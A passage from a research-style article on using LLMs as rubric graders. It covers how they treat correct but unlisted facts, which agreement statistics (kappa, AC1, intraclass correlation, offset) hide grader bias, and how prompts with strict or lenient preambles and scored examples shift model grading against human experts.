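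*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) found similar problems in ratings of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, and one often kept to the middle of the scale. Correcting for these differences changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries. Such corrections make expert ratings a better target, but they can't remove errors that all the raters share, such as overlooking the same false claim.

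Nagl instead adopts the standard of examination law, under which examiners must apply stated criteria and give reasons for the grade. Credit for unlisted facts can then be unfair, because one examiner may reward the relief at rest while another ignores it. It can also be impossible to audit. If the cardiologist adds a point for a good overall impression, there is no stated reason for a second marker to check or for a student who did not get the point to contest. Nagl therefore rejects a pool of points that markers award on overall impression.

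But a closed list of criteria can be unfair too, and it does not guarantee a sound grade. In a Polish exam study that Nagl describes, a model grader gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, even though it had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

Nagl does not defend a closed list. German examination law protects defensible alternative answers and treats a point scheme as an aid from which the examiner may depart. Nagl would allow a limited number of points, for instance up to a tenth of the total, for an unforeseen but sound solution if the examiner gives a written reason. On Mr Miller's five-point rubric, that limit would be half a point, so the cardiologist's extra point would be too generous.

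The teacher can decide how large the bonus should be. It matters more that the cardiologist can name the relief at rest, explain its diagnostic value and give the same credit to every student who mentioned it. A 5 given this way is an expert judgment that also applies a standard others can check. A 5 based on a general impression would be much harder to defend, and we can't tell from the score alone how the cardiologist reached it.

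### Feedback, exams and benchmarks

In feedback on practice work, a grader can acknowledge an unlisted fact without giving points for it. For example, it can tell the student that the answer left out sweating but that relief at rest was a useful observation. A mistake does less harm here than in an exam, although mistaken praise could still teach a student something wrong. Nagl considers practice feedback the best-supported use in legal education, but notes that nobody has tested whether model-written feedback improves learning in law.

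In formal exams, equal treatment and a right to reasons matter more. German law requires the examiner to read each script personally and decide the grade, so Nagl wants a model to refer unforeseen answers to the examiner. A model could also act as a second reader and flag scripts where its total differs from the examiner's. Researchers who reviewed the largest discrepancies on US law exams found errors by both the professor and the model. Nagl found no study that tested an automatic grader on legal answers with defensible alternative solutions, the closest legal equivalent of unlisted facts.

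A benchmark has no student who needs to understand or contest a mark, so the right treatment of unlisted facts depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A closed list works for testing whether systems report essential facts, such as a patient's allergies. If the benchmark is meant to measure how useful a summary is to a doctor, its developers need to check whether doctors prefer the highest-scoring summaries.

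## Measuring the gap between model and human graders

Statistics on agreement between an LLM grader and human experts describe how the grader handles listed facts, but most do not show whether it is too harsh or too generous. None of the published studies below added a correct, relevant but unlisted fact to an answer and measured how the score changed, so their evidence about unlisted facts is indirect. A direct test would not be hard to run, and some proposed designs appear after the statistics.

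### Two hundred judgments

Suppose 40 students each summarise Mr Miller's record, and a cardiologist and an LLM grader each mark every summary on the same five criteria. This produces 200 pairs of verdicts.

| | Grader: met | Grader: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist: met | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| Cardiologist: unmet | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 88 | 112 | 200 |

Exact agreement is the share of judgments on which both graders give the same verdict, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. It is easy to understand but doesn't account for agreement by chance. A grader that marked every criterion as met without reading anything would agree with the cardiologist 60% of the time.

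Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. The cardiologist marks 60% of the criteria met and the grader marks 44% met. If both assigned verdicts at random at those rates, they would agree on "met" 26.4% of the time (0.60 × 0.44) and on "unmet" 22.4% of the time (0.40 × 0.56), or 48.8% in total. They actually agree 80% of the time. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.488) / (1 − 0.488) = 0.61.

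Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. The average of the two rates of "met" verdicts is 52%, so the estimated chance agreement is 2 × 0.52 × 0.48, or 0.499. AC1 is then (0.80 − 0.499) / (1 − 0.499) = 0.60.

The offset is the grader's average minus the cardiologist's, so 44% − 60% = −16 percentage points. This lowers the average student's score by 0.8 points out of five. The grader agrees with the cardiologist on 70% of the criteria the cardiologist marked met and 95% of those marked unmet. Of its 40 errors, 36 are false rejections and 4 are false credits.

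Kappa and AC1 do not show this. Suppose another grader makes 20 errors of each kind. Exact agreement is still 80% and the offset is zero, but kappa falls to 0.58 while AC1 rises slightly, to 0.62. Kappa is therefore a little higher for the lopsided grader than for the balanced one. *Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI*, a study of how radiologists read scans, describes this as one of two known paradoxes of kappa, in which unbalanced totals can produce a higher value than balanced ones.

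The other paradox appears when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose the teacher writes an easier rubric and the cardiologist marks 180 of the 200 criteria as met. The grader agrees on 155 of those and on 5 of the 20 unmet ones. Exact agreement is again 80%, but kappa is only 0.09 and AC1 is 0.74. In the scenarios modeled in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox becomes noticeable once the more common category exceeds 60% of cases. It also occurs in real data. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, two clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same patients.

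Researchers often recommend AC1 for lopsided data because it is more stable, but it can make a grader look better than it is. An AC1 of 0.74 looks respectable, even when the grader detected only a quarter of the missing facts. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing AC1 with kappa, so labels such as "substantial", which were devised for kappa, do not apply to AC1.

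Many benchmarks instead report macro F1, which gives met and unmet verdicts equal weight. It is 0.80 for the grader in the table and drops to 0.54 with the easier rubric because the grader performs poorly on unmet criteria. If the cardiologist's and grader's verdicts were swapped, macro F1 and kappa would stay the same, but the offset would change from −16 to +16.

### Statistics for whole scores

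When grades have more than two levels, the size of a disagreement matters too. Suppose a cardiologist gives four summaries 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. A harsh grader gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an erratic grader gives them 3, 2, 5 and 4.

| Statistic | Harsh grader | Erratic grader |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.60 |
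| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 point | 1 point |
| Offset | −1 point | 0 points |

Quadratic-weighted kappa squares each difference in scores, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. The statistic is one minus the ratio of the average squared difference to the average expected if the same scores were paired at random. For the harsh grader, these averages are 1 and 3.5, so kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71, which is respectable even though the grader never gave the same score as the cardiologist.

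Kappa also depends on how the scores are spread. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* warns that kappa can be misleadingly high or low when most scores bunch together, so it also reports the share of score pairs within one point of each other. For the same reason, *Exposía* (2026), which covers students' research proposals, reports a version of kappa that isn't corrected for chance, alongside the offset. Kappa values from different scales also aren't comparable. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), an LLM grader's kappa fell when the scale had three or five categories instead of two.

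The intraclass correlation, which Lin used to compare six graders, has a consistency version and an absolute-agreement version. The consistency version ignores a constant gap between graders, so the harsh grader gets a perfect 1.00. The absolute-agreement version counts that gap as error. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of systematic bias. The erratic grader's consistency value is slightly below its absolute-agreement value, but this is an artifact of having only four summaries. Both values fall when the summaries are similar in quality, even if the grader's errors are no larger.

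Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors regardless of direction, so it can't distinguish the two graders, even though adding a point to every score would correct the harsh grader but not the erratic one. The offset does distinguish them, but the erratic grader's errors cancel out, so it would look perfect if judged by offset alone. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) therefore counts a grader as well aligned with people only if its quadratic-weighted kappa is close to 1 and its offset is close to 0, which seems a sensible minimum.

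An offset is also an average over students. If a grader wrongly withholds one point from one student in ten and grades the rest correctly, its offset is −0.1 points, which looks trivial. Errors should roughly follow this pattern if unlisted facts matter in only a few summaries.

### What agreement on criteria leaves out

Suppose a developer improves the grader until it matches the cardiologist on all 200 criteria. Exact agreement is 100%, kappa and AC1 are 1, and the offset is zero. Ten of the students omitted only the sweating but mentioned that the pain eases when Mr Miller rests. When the teacher asks for an overall mark out of five, the cardiologist gives each of those ten students a 5, but the grader gives them a 4.

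The grader and the cardiologist disagree about a quarter of the class, but this doesn't change any number in the table of 200 judgments, because the table counts only verdicts on criteria the teacher wrote down. Relief at rest is not one of those criteria, so agreement on the criteria can be perfect even when the grader and an expert who judges the whole summary disagree.

The best-known validations of LLM graders have the same limitation. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) includes 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether answers in medical conversations met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 against these verdicts. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between GPT-4.1 and physicians. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered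 "met" would have 77% exact agreement but a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

Physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases in this test, so matching them is a modest achievement. A few unusually harsh physicians were not the main cause of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to who the physician was, and dropping the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Disagreement was more likely when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but these problems explained only a small part of it.

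These verdicts also cover only 34 general criteria, whereas the benchmark has 48,562 criteria, most of them specific to one conversation. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma 4 31B reached a macro F1 of 0.698 against the physicians, slightly above the 0.672 that physicians reached against their colleagues. But when it graded answers by the model gpt-oss-120b, its scores were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark, and 6.4 points lower on the general criteria alone, than those OpenAI had published with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Gemma therefore scores higher or lower than GPT-4.1 depending on the type of criterion. The specific criteria most resemble a checklist of facts, and the physicians' verdicts don't show which of the two models grades those correctly.

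In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check in law and finance. Professionals wrote 1,100 tasks, each with 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two experts and three models graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks.

| Grader | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
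| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Akyürek and colleagues reasonably concluded that two of the models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, and chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. However, the hypothetical grader in the table of 200 judgments has a kappa of 0.61 and a macro F1 of 0.80, which makes it indistinguishable from o4-mini on these two statistics, even though it lowers the average student's score by 16 percentage points. If o4-mini had a similar offset, neither statistic would show it.

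PRBench's rubrics are supposed to be "collectively exhaustive", meaning that together the criteria cover every aspect of a perfect response, including every relevant fact. An independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and the experts agreed on the validity of 93.9%. This check can catch a bad criterion but not a missing one, because the experts marked only the criteria already listed.

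The problem remains even when the experts had no part in writing the rubric. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior Chinese physicians who had not developed the rubrics checked an automated grader's verdicts on 159 answers by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers compared each physician with a reference based on the other two, which gives a fair idea of how well a competent human does. But they asked the physicians only whether each listed criterion was met.

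Sharing a list of criteria can even make graders appear to agree. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini could tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones. It measured the chance that a complete answer gets a higher score than an incomplete one, so 0.5 is guessing. For HealthBench, GPT-4.1 determined which answers were complete by checking each one against the clinicians' criteria. The three models scored 0.85 to 0.93 when they graded with those same criteria, but only 0.50 to 0.66 with general scales for completeness.

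DeLucia and colleagues rightly set the high figures aside as circular. The figures show that several models apply one list in much the same way, but not that a clinician who read the answer without the list would consider it complete.

### Adding facts to a summary

The most direct way to measure the gap is to alter a summary by one sentence and see which graders change their scores. The following proposed design has no results yet.

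Start with a summary that mentions three of Mr Miller's five listed facts, so that its score has room to rise. Then make four more versions, each with one extra sentence of similar length in the same place:

- a listed fact: "He is sweating."
- a correct unlisted fact: "The pain eases when he rests."
- a false fact: "The pain gets worse when he rests."
- an irrelevant fact: "He is wearing a blue shirt."

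The LLM grader scores every version several times, because its scores vary between runs. Experts give each version an overall rating, but no expert sees two versions of the same summary, since the added sentence would then give the purpose away. Different kinds of graders should produce different patterns:

| Type of grader | Listed fact | Correct unlisted fact | False fact | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
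| Follows a closed list | Higher | Same | Same | Same |
| Rewards relevant content | Higher | Higher | Lower | Same |
| Rewards length | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Penalises all extra content | Higher | Lower | Lower | Lower |

The false and irrelevant facts are needed to interpret the score change from the unlisted one. If mentioning the relief at rest raises a score by half a point and mentioning the blue shirt does too, the grader is probably rewarding length. Suppose instead that the experts' average rises by 0.5 points for the relief and 0.1 for the shirt, while the LLM grader's score doesn't change for either. The experts then value the relief at 0.4 points more than an irrelevant sentence, and the LLM grader's score reflects none of that difference.

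The test needs many summaries and several unlisted facts of varying importance, because one summary of one patient would prove little. If the effect of adding the fact varies between summaries with a standard deviation of half a point, 40 summaries give a standard error of about 0.08 points, small enough to detect an average effect of a quarter of a point. Independent experts should choose the unlisted facts, because a researcher who picks only the most striking ones will find a larger gap than students would encounter in practice.

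Another version could repeat a listed fact in the same words. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) includes a similar test because earlier research found that repeating an essay's text changed an older automated system's scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. That system was not an LLM grader, but the result is a good reason to check whether a grader's scores depend on the number of sentences.

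Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness* (2026), come closest to this design. They took answers from HealthBench and from WildBench, a more general benchmark, and damaged them by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences or adding irrelevant ones. Reversing the meaning lowered scores sharply, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench relative to the share of the answer changed. Irrelevant additions had much less effect. Lowering the score by even 25% often required changing more than 35% of the sentences.

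*RubricRobustness* treats this tolerance of padding as a weakness, which it is in a benchmark meant to measure answer quality. But if the rubric is a fixed list with no criterion about relevance, the grader is right to ignore padding, and it should ignore the relief at rest for the same reason. The experiment can't confirm this because it added no sentences that were both correct and relevant.

The proposed test includes a listed fact because a grader that ignores everything would also leave the score unchanged when a student adds an unlisted fact. This is a realistic concern with small models. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pairs of answers to HealthBench questions, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The grader's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and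 reversed the criterion, the verdict changed for 16.8% of answers by Gemma and 32.2% of answers by Llama.

Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote the paired answers and the reversed criteria, so some pairs may not have been true opposites despite a manual check. The grader is also far weaker than those people now use for serious grading. Still, anyone testing how a grader responds to unlisted facts should first show that it responds to listed ones.

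Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the grader's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the answer, and it did better than chance. Some predictability is expected because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts, too.

### Comparing three scores and finding the reasons

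Insertion tests use artificial changes, so they can't show how often unlisted facts matter in students' real work. Another proposal is to measure this by collecting three scores for each real summary: the LLM grader's checklist score, an expert's score on the same checklist, and another expert's overall rating on the same scale.

Suppose a summary gets 3 from the grader, 4 from an expert using the checklist, and 5 from an expert giving an overall rating without it. The grader is two points below the overall rating. One of those points is a false rejection, which a better grader could avoid. The other is the difference between the two expert ratings, which would remain even if the grader applied the checklist perfectly. Averaged over many summaries, the two parts still add up exactly to the total offset, whereas kappa values don't add up this way.

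Separate experts should give the checklist scores and the overall ratings, because someone who has just ticked off five facts may let the total influence their overall rating. Several experts should do each job, or one person's harshness will look like a defect in the rubric. A similar comparison matters when developers train models on rubric scores, since people's preferences without a rubric may differ from those the rubric implies.

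One expert's overall rating may be higher than another's checklist score because the summary contains an unlisted fact, but also because it reads well or the rater forgave an error. Experts could therefore mark every passage that raised or lowered their rating, and a second person could match those passages to the criteria. Passages that raised the rating but match no criterion may contain unlisted facts. Lumley's study of English tests suggests that raters' explanations can be rationalisations, so it would be worth deleting some marked passages and asking new experts to rate the summaries. If the rating falls when the relief at rest is deleted, that fact probably did raise the original rating.

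DeLucia and colleagues show why reasons are worth collecting, though they studied omissions rather than credit. In 8,725 cases, a model and the clinicians' reference both classed an answer as incomplete. The omissions the model cited matched the clinician's in only 24.6% of these cases, partly overlapped in 45.2%, and differed entirely in 30.2%.

In one case, a pregnant woman had asked about lifting weights. The clinician criticized the answer for not warning her against weights that could fall on her abdomen. The model's critique was that the answer didn't explain when to stop exercising and seek care, or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia. An agreement statistic counts this case as agreement, even though the two graders gave different reasons.

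The exact percentages call for some caution because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three graders in the study, also compared the reasons. It worked from ten hand-labelled examples of each type of agreement. A human check of a few hundred cases would make the figures more convincing.

### When models agree with one another

Agreement among several LLM graders is not a reliable substitute for expert ratings, even though expert ratings are expensive. If five models all follow Mr Miller's rubric, all five will give the student a 4, while the cardiologist gives a 5. Editing the rubric may also make the models agree more with each other without bringing their scores any closer to human ratings.

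*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement among models, among people, and between models and people. Three people and five models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) rated the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, finance and everyday life. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

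| Criterion | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

For linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (made-up content), the models agreed with one another as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. The models' scores alone would not reveal this gap. It was far smaller for task quality, which Mukherjee and colleagues describe as the one criterion with a verifiable answer. When judging hallucinations, the four newly tested models had no source to check the answers against, because the prompt told them to rely on general knowledge and the text in front of them.

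How researchers combine the human ratings can change the conclusion. On task quality, the models' average correlation with one person at a time was 0.42, slightly below the 0.47 between two people. Their average correlation with the mean of all three people was higher, at 0.52, because averaging cancels out some of the individual quirks in people's scores. Comparing that 0.52 with the 0.47 between two people would wrongly suggest that the models outperform people.

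Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether combining models helps. They compared both the models' average score and a third person's score with the mean score of two other people. The correlations given here are approximate, converted from the angles they report. For linguistic acceptability, going from one model to five raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.38, while the third person reached 0.43. For task quality, it rose from 0.49 to 0.63, passing the third person's 0.55. Averaging thus removed individual models' errors but not the ones they shared. For hallucinations, the five-model average reached 0.41, close to the third person's 0.44, so the evidence of a lasting gap is weaker there.

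Some examples suggest what the models overlooked. In one, a person asked in Kannada how to complain about a local health centre that demanded money for treatment. The models favoured detailed instructions for filing a complaint. Human graders also wanted the answer to recognise that the patient might fear retaliation and would still depend on the same centre. No criterion mentions fear of retaliation, so this resembles an unlisted fact. However, Mukherjee and colleagues picked the examples by hand and present them as illustrations, not evidence.

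Models can also share a preference unrelated to the criteria. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine small models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, to choose between a human-written summary and a machine-written one of about the same length. The models rarely chose the human one. Eight of the nine preferred the machine-written summary more strongly when the two summaries shared less wording. Fang and colleagues did not ask people which summaries they preferred, so the models may sometimes have been right. But if a cardiologist and a chatbot select different facts from Mr Miller's record, a panel of such models could almost unanimously prefer the chatbot's selection, regardless of which is more useful to a doctor.

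## Changing the grader's prompt

A teacher who wants a grader to treat the relief at rest differently can keep Mr Miller's rubric and tell the grader how literally to read the criteria, show it summaries that an expert has already scored, ask it to reason before it scores, or send it the criteria one at a time. Researchers have tested all four changes, but none of the experiments below added a correct unlisted fact to an answer. They measure overall strictness and agreement with people, so any conclusion about unlisted facts is an inference.

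### Closed and open instructions

A closed instruction limits the grader to the listed criteria. An open one lets it accept other wording, credit unlisted content, or both. The table shows how a grader that obeys each of three sample instructions should treat two sentences about Mr Miller.

| Sample instruction | "His shirt was soaked through" | "The pain eases when he rests" |
|---|---|---|
| Closed: "Judge only the listed criteria. Other content neither earns nor loses points." | Credit only if the grader takes it to mean sweating | No credit |
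| Open about wording: "Accept any wording that clearly expresses a listed fact." | Probably credit | No credit |
| Open about content: "Also give up to one point for other correct, relevant facts." | Credit only if the grader takes it to mean sweating | Credit |

The two grading policies in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* differ mainly in how generously the grader interprets the criteria. The baseline policy requires explicit evidence and complete justification, while the liberal policy allows partial credit for "valid mathematical ideas even when notation or presentation is imperfect". Under both policies, the prompt template tells the grader to mark only according to the rubric, so it isn't clear whether a valid method that the rubric omits could earn credit.

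Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, two versions of ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 28 students' answers to seven discrete mathematics questions. All six models came closer to the human marks under the liberal policy. Their average errors per question fell from 2.22–2.52 points to 1.87–2.11 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the whole exam fell from 12.7 points to 8.0.

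Higher marks alone could account for much of the drop in error. The researchers added the liberal policy because preliminary marks had been too harsh, so raising every mark equally would have reduced the error. The paper doesn't report the offset, which would help show how much of the drop came from higher marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exam totals also correlated less well with the human totals under the liberal policy (0.34) than under the baseline (0.58), though with 28 students this could easily be chance. Its correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.77 on the first question and fell from 0.42 to 0.08 on the last.

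The paper warns that a liberal prompt can lead a grader to credit reasoning that isn't in the answer. It recommends giving credit only when the grader can identify a fragment of the answer that supports the criterion. This should make a grader less likely to treat the phrase "textbook cardiac chest pain" as a mention of pain in the left arm.

If the prompt leaves open which facts can earn credit, it should require the grader to quote the record as well as the student's summary. Suppose a student writes that Mr Miller's pain eased after a nitroglycerin spray, which would be typical of heart pain. The grader could quote that sentence from the summary even though the record mentions no spray.

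None of the studies in this section compared scores with and without an instruction to credit other correct, relevant facts. The exam board AQA gives its human examiners such an instruction, but they also meet before marking to agree on how to mark unusual answers. A model that marks each summary in a fresh call can't do that, so it may credit one student for mentioning relief at rest but not another.

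### Strict and lenient preambles

Some prompts tell the grader how strict to be without specifying what earns credit. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, found that a short preamble like this can ruin a model's grading. They used a 35-point computer vision exam taken by 570 students, with two human graders for every submission. Their neutral prompt calls the model a "strict but fair teaching assistant". The strict version calls it harsh, tells it to award the minimum defensible score for any task that is incomplete, buggy or off the rubric, and adds, "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

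Habibullah and colleagues treated a model as unusable if its average error reached 8 points, about three times the average difference of 2.6 points between the two human graders' totals. All 17 open-weight models stayed below that limit with the neutral prompt, but 14 exceeded it with the strict one. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave almost every student zero. Larger models were not reliably more accurate. GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, had an error of 21 points, while a Qwen model with 7 billion stayed just under the limit.

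Without the other two sentences, the word "harsh" had little effect, changing the errors of three test models by less than two points. By itself, the ban on partial credit made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B give zeros. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the sentence about the minimum score led to a larger error (15.6 points) than the ban did (12.9 points).

The ban contradicts the rubric, which gives points for parts of a task. A grader that obeys the ban is therefore stricter but adheres to the rubric less. In one case, both human graders gave a student 12 out of 12 on a question. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B gave a score of 0, even though it listed completed work worth 10 points in its explanation.

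Habibullah and colleagues considered whether the conflict between the ban and the rubric's breakdown of points caused such failures. If so, removing the breakdown should have reduced the error, but the error rose in all five models they tested. They do not settle on a cause.

The strict preamble made ten of the 17 models worse and seven better on a second exam, in machine learning, which 1,038 students had taken. Most of the models had graded this exam too generously with the neutral prompt, so the extra harshness cancelled part of the error.

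Commercial models were more robust, but strict and lenient preambles still changed their marks. The table gives each model's offset, in points, from the average of the two human graders.

| Exam and grader | Strict | Neutral | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (35 points) | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | −4.3 | −1.7 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | −6.8 | −4.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | −5.4 | −1.8 | +4.0 |
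| Machine learning (about 65 points) | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.4 | +1.2 | +5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −3.6 | −2.0 | +7.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 | +1.2 | +3.5 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | −7.8 | +6.0 | +17.8 |

The lenient preamble reduced GPT-5.4's average error on the computer vision exam from 4.7 points to 2.7, because the model had been too harsh. On the machine learning exam, the same preamble raised the error from 4.3 to 8.3. Flash-Lite's grades were too high by more than a quarter of the available points.

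General leniency is therefore a poor way to reward students for mentioning the relief at rest, because it can also raise the marks of students who wrote nothing extra. Demanding minimum scores is an equally poor way to enforce a closed list. In both cases, the teacher would do better to name the content that counts.

Including a reference answer in the prompt can also make a grader too literal. With the neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B often marked students down for valid differences from the reference solution, such as using other variable names or ordering neural network layers differently. Removing the solution reduced its error on the computer vision exam by 3.1 points but did not help on the machine learning exam. For Flash-Lite, removing the solution changed the offset from −1.8 points to +3.3 and increased the error. A reference answer seems to keep some graders from marking too generously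 and make others penalise correct work, so a teacher has to test its effect on the model in use.

### Scored examples

Stadler and colleagues tested prompts with scored examples on summaries like the one about Mr Miller. Medical students had written the 122 summaries, in English or German, about six virtual patients in internal medicine. Two experts had scored each summary on the six criteria and settled their differences by discussion. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and the much smaller Mistral 7B scored every summary five times with each of four prompts, which produced 58,560 scores.

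All four prompts contained the rubric and the patient's case. The table shows what else each prompt contained and the grader's average agreement with the experts. The agreement measure is Gwet's AC1 for the yes-or-no criteria and AC2, its counterpart for ordered scales, for the others.

| Added to the rubric and case | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
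| "Let's think step by step" | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Three scored examples | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Three scored examples, the reasons for their scores, and the cue | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

The prompt that included examples with reasons gave the best average for every model. With it, Claude's scores matched the experts' exactly on 71% of judgments, up from 59% with the rubric alone, or about 4.3 of the six criteria per summary instead of 3.5. Mistral Large rose only from 76% to 77% because it already agreed well with the experts.

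Claude's agreement rose most on the use of precise clinical descriptors, from 0.33 to 0.71. On turning findings into higher-order concepts, it rose from 0.41 to 0.74. These criteria depend on conventions, such as how many descriptors earn full marks. A worked example can show these conventions, which a short description may not convey.

Agreement on the global score stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 with all four prompts. A fact like the relief at rest could count most easily towards this score. The examples therefore brought Claude closer to the experts mainly on the narrower criteria, and that improvement is weak evidence about whether the examples changed how Claude treats unlisted facts.

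Examples without reasons lowered Mistral Large's average from 0.82 to 0.73. Its agreement on factual accuracy was 0.53 with this prompt and 0.85 once the prompt included the reasons. Mistral 7B's agreement on factual accuracy fell from 0.84 with only the rubric to 0.45 with examples without reasons.

The choice of examples may explain this. Stadler and colleagues picked three summaries that together showed every possible score, so at least one had to fail on factual accuracy, although most summaries in the full set were accurate. A model given one failure in three examples, with no explanation, may overestimate how common failures are or infer the wrong reason for the failure. Stadler and colleagues didn't test this, but it is a good reason to explain the scores in any example.

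The experiment has several limits. The reference is a single consensus between two experts, and without a figure for how well experts agree independently, we can't easily judge how good 0.77 is. The researchers refined their prompts mainly on Mistral 7B. The newest of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, and stronger models may need examples less. The experiment also didn't test unlisted facts separately, and an agreement coefficient doesn't show whether examples made a model stricter or more generous.

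Poličar, Špendl and colleagues (2025), in *Automated assignment grading with large language models*, did measure the direction. They used models to grade written answers in a bioinformatics course with 119 students at the University of Ljubljana. Teaching assistants marked 670 answers to 36 questions, and GPT-4o and five versions of Llama 3, one of them adapted by Nvidia, judged the same answers against each criterion. The full prompt contained the rubric and up to ten marked answers, chosen to show different combinations of met and unmet criteria.

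The models marked the fewest criteria as met when given only the rubric, and were too generous when given only the examples. With both, they fell in between and came closest to the teaching assistants on average. But the share of correct verdicts was much the same with all three prompts, so the examples seem to have changed the balance between false rejections and false credits more than the total number of errors.

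Habibullah and colleagues saw a similar shift when they added two worked examples per question. Flash-Lite's offset on the computer vision exam moved from −1.8 points to +1.1, while its average error fell only from 3.3 to 3.0. Qwen3-Coder 30B's error fell more, from 4.5 to 3.3. A stronger Gemini model produced the scores and reasons in these examples, so a teacher may not need to mark many answers by hand.

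Two questions in the Ljubljana course were open-ended, so listing every correct answer in advance was impractical. With the full prompt, the models graded these correctly about 80% to 90% of the time. This is limited evidence that they can judge unlisted facts, because students averaged 90% on these two questions and a grader that accepted nearly everything might have done as well. On open-ended and hard questions, the models did markedly worse with examples alone than with examples and a rubric, probably because ten answers can't represent everything students might write.

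Examples don't always help with clinical summaries. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford et al., 2025) compared several prompting and training methods on 200 AI-generated summaries of patient records, keeping 40 for the final test. The graders used an instrument with nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The instrument doesn't list facts for each patient, so it leaves more room for a fact nobody anticipated than Mr Miller's checklist does.

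According to *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review of model graders in healthcare, scored examples made GPT-4o and other models grade worse in that study, whereas they helped GPT-4o in the study by Stadler and colleagues. One possible reason is prompt length. A student's summary of one virtual patient is short, but a summary of several clinical documents draws on a lot of source text, and including that text in the examples makes the prompt very long. The different instruments used in the two studies could also matter.

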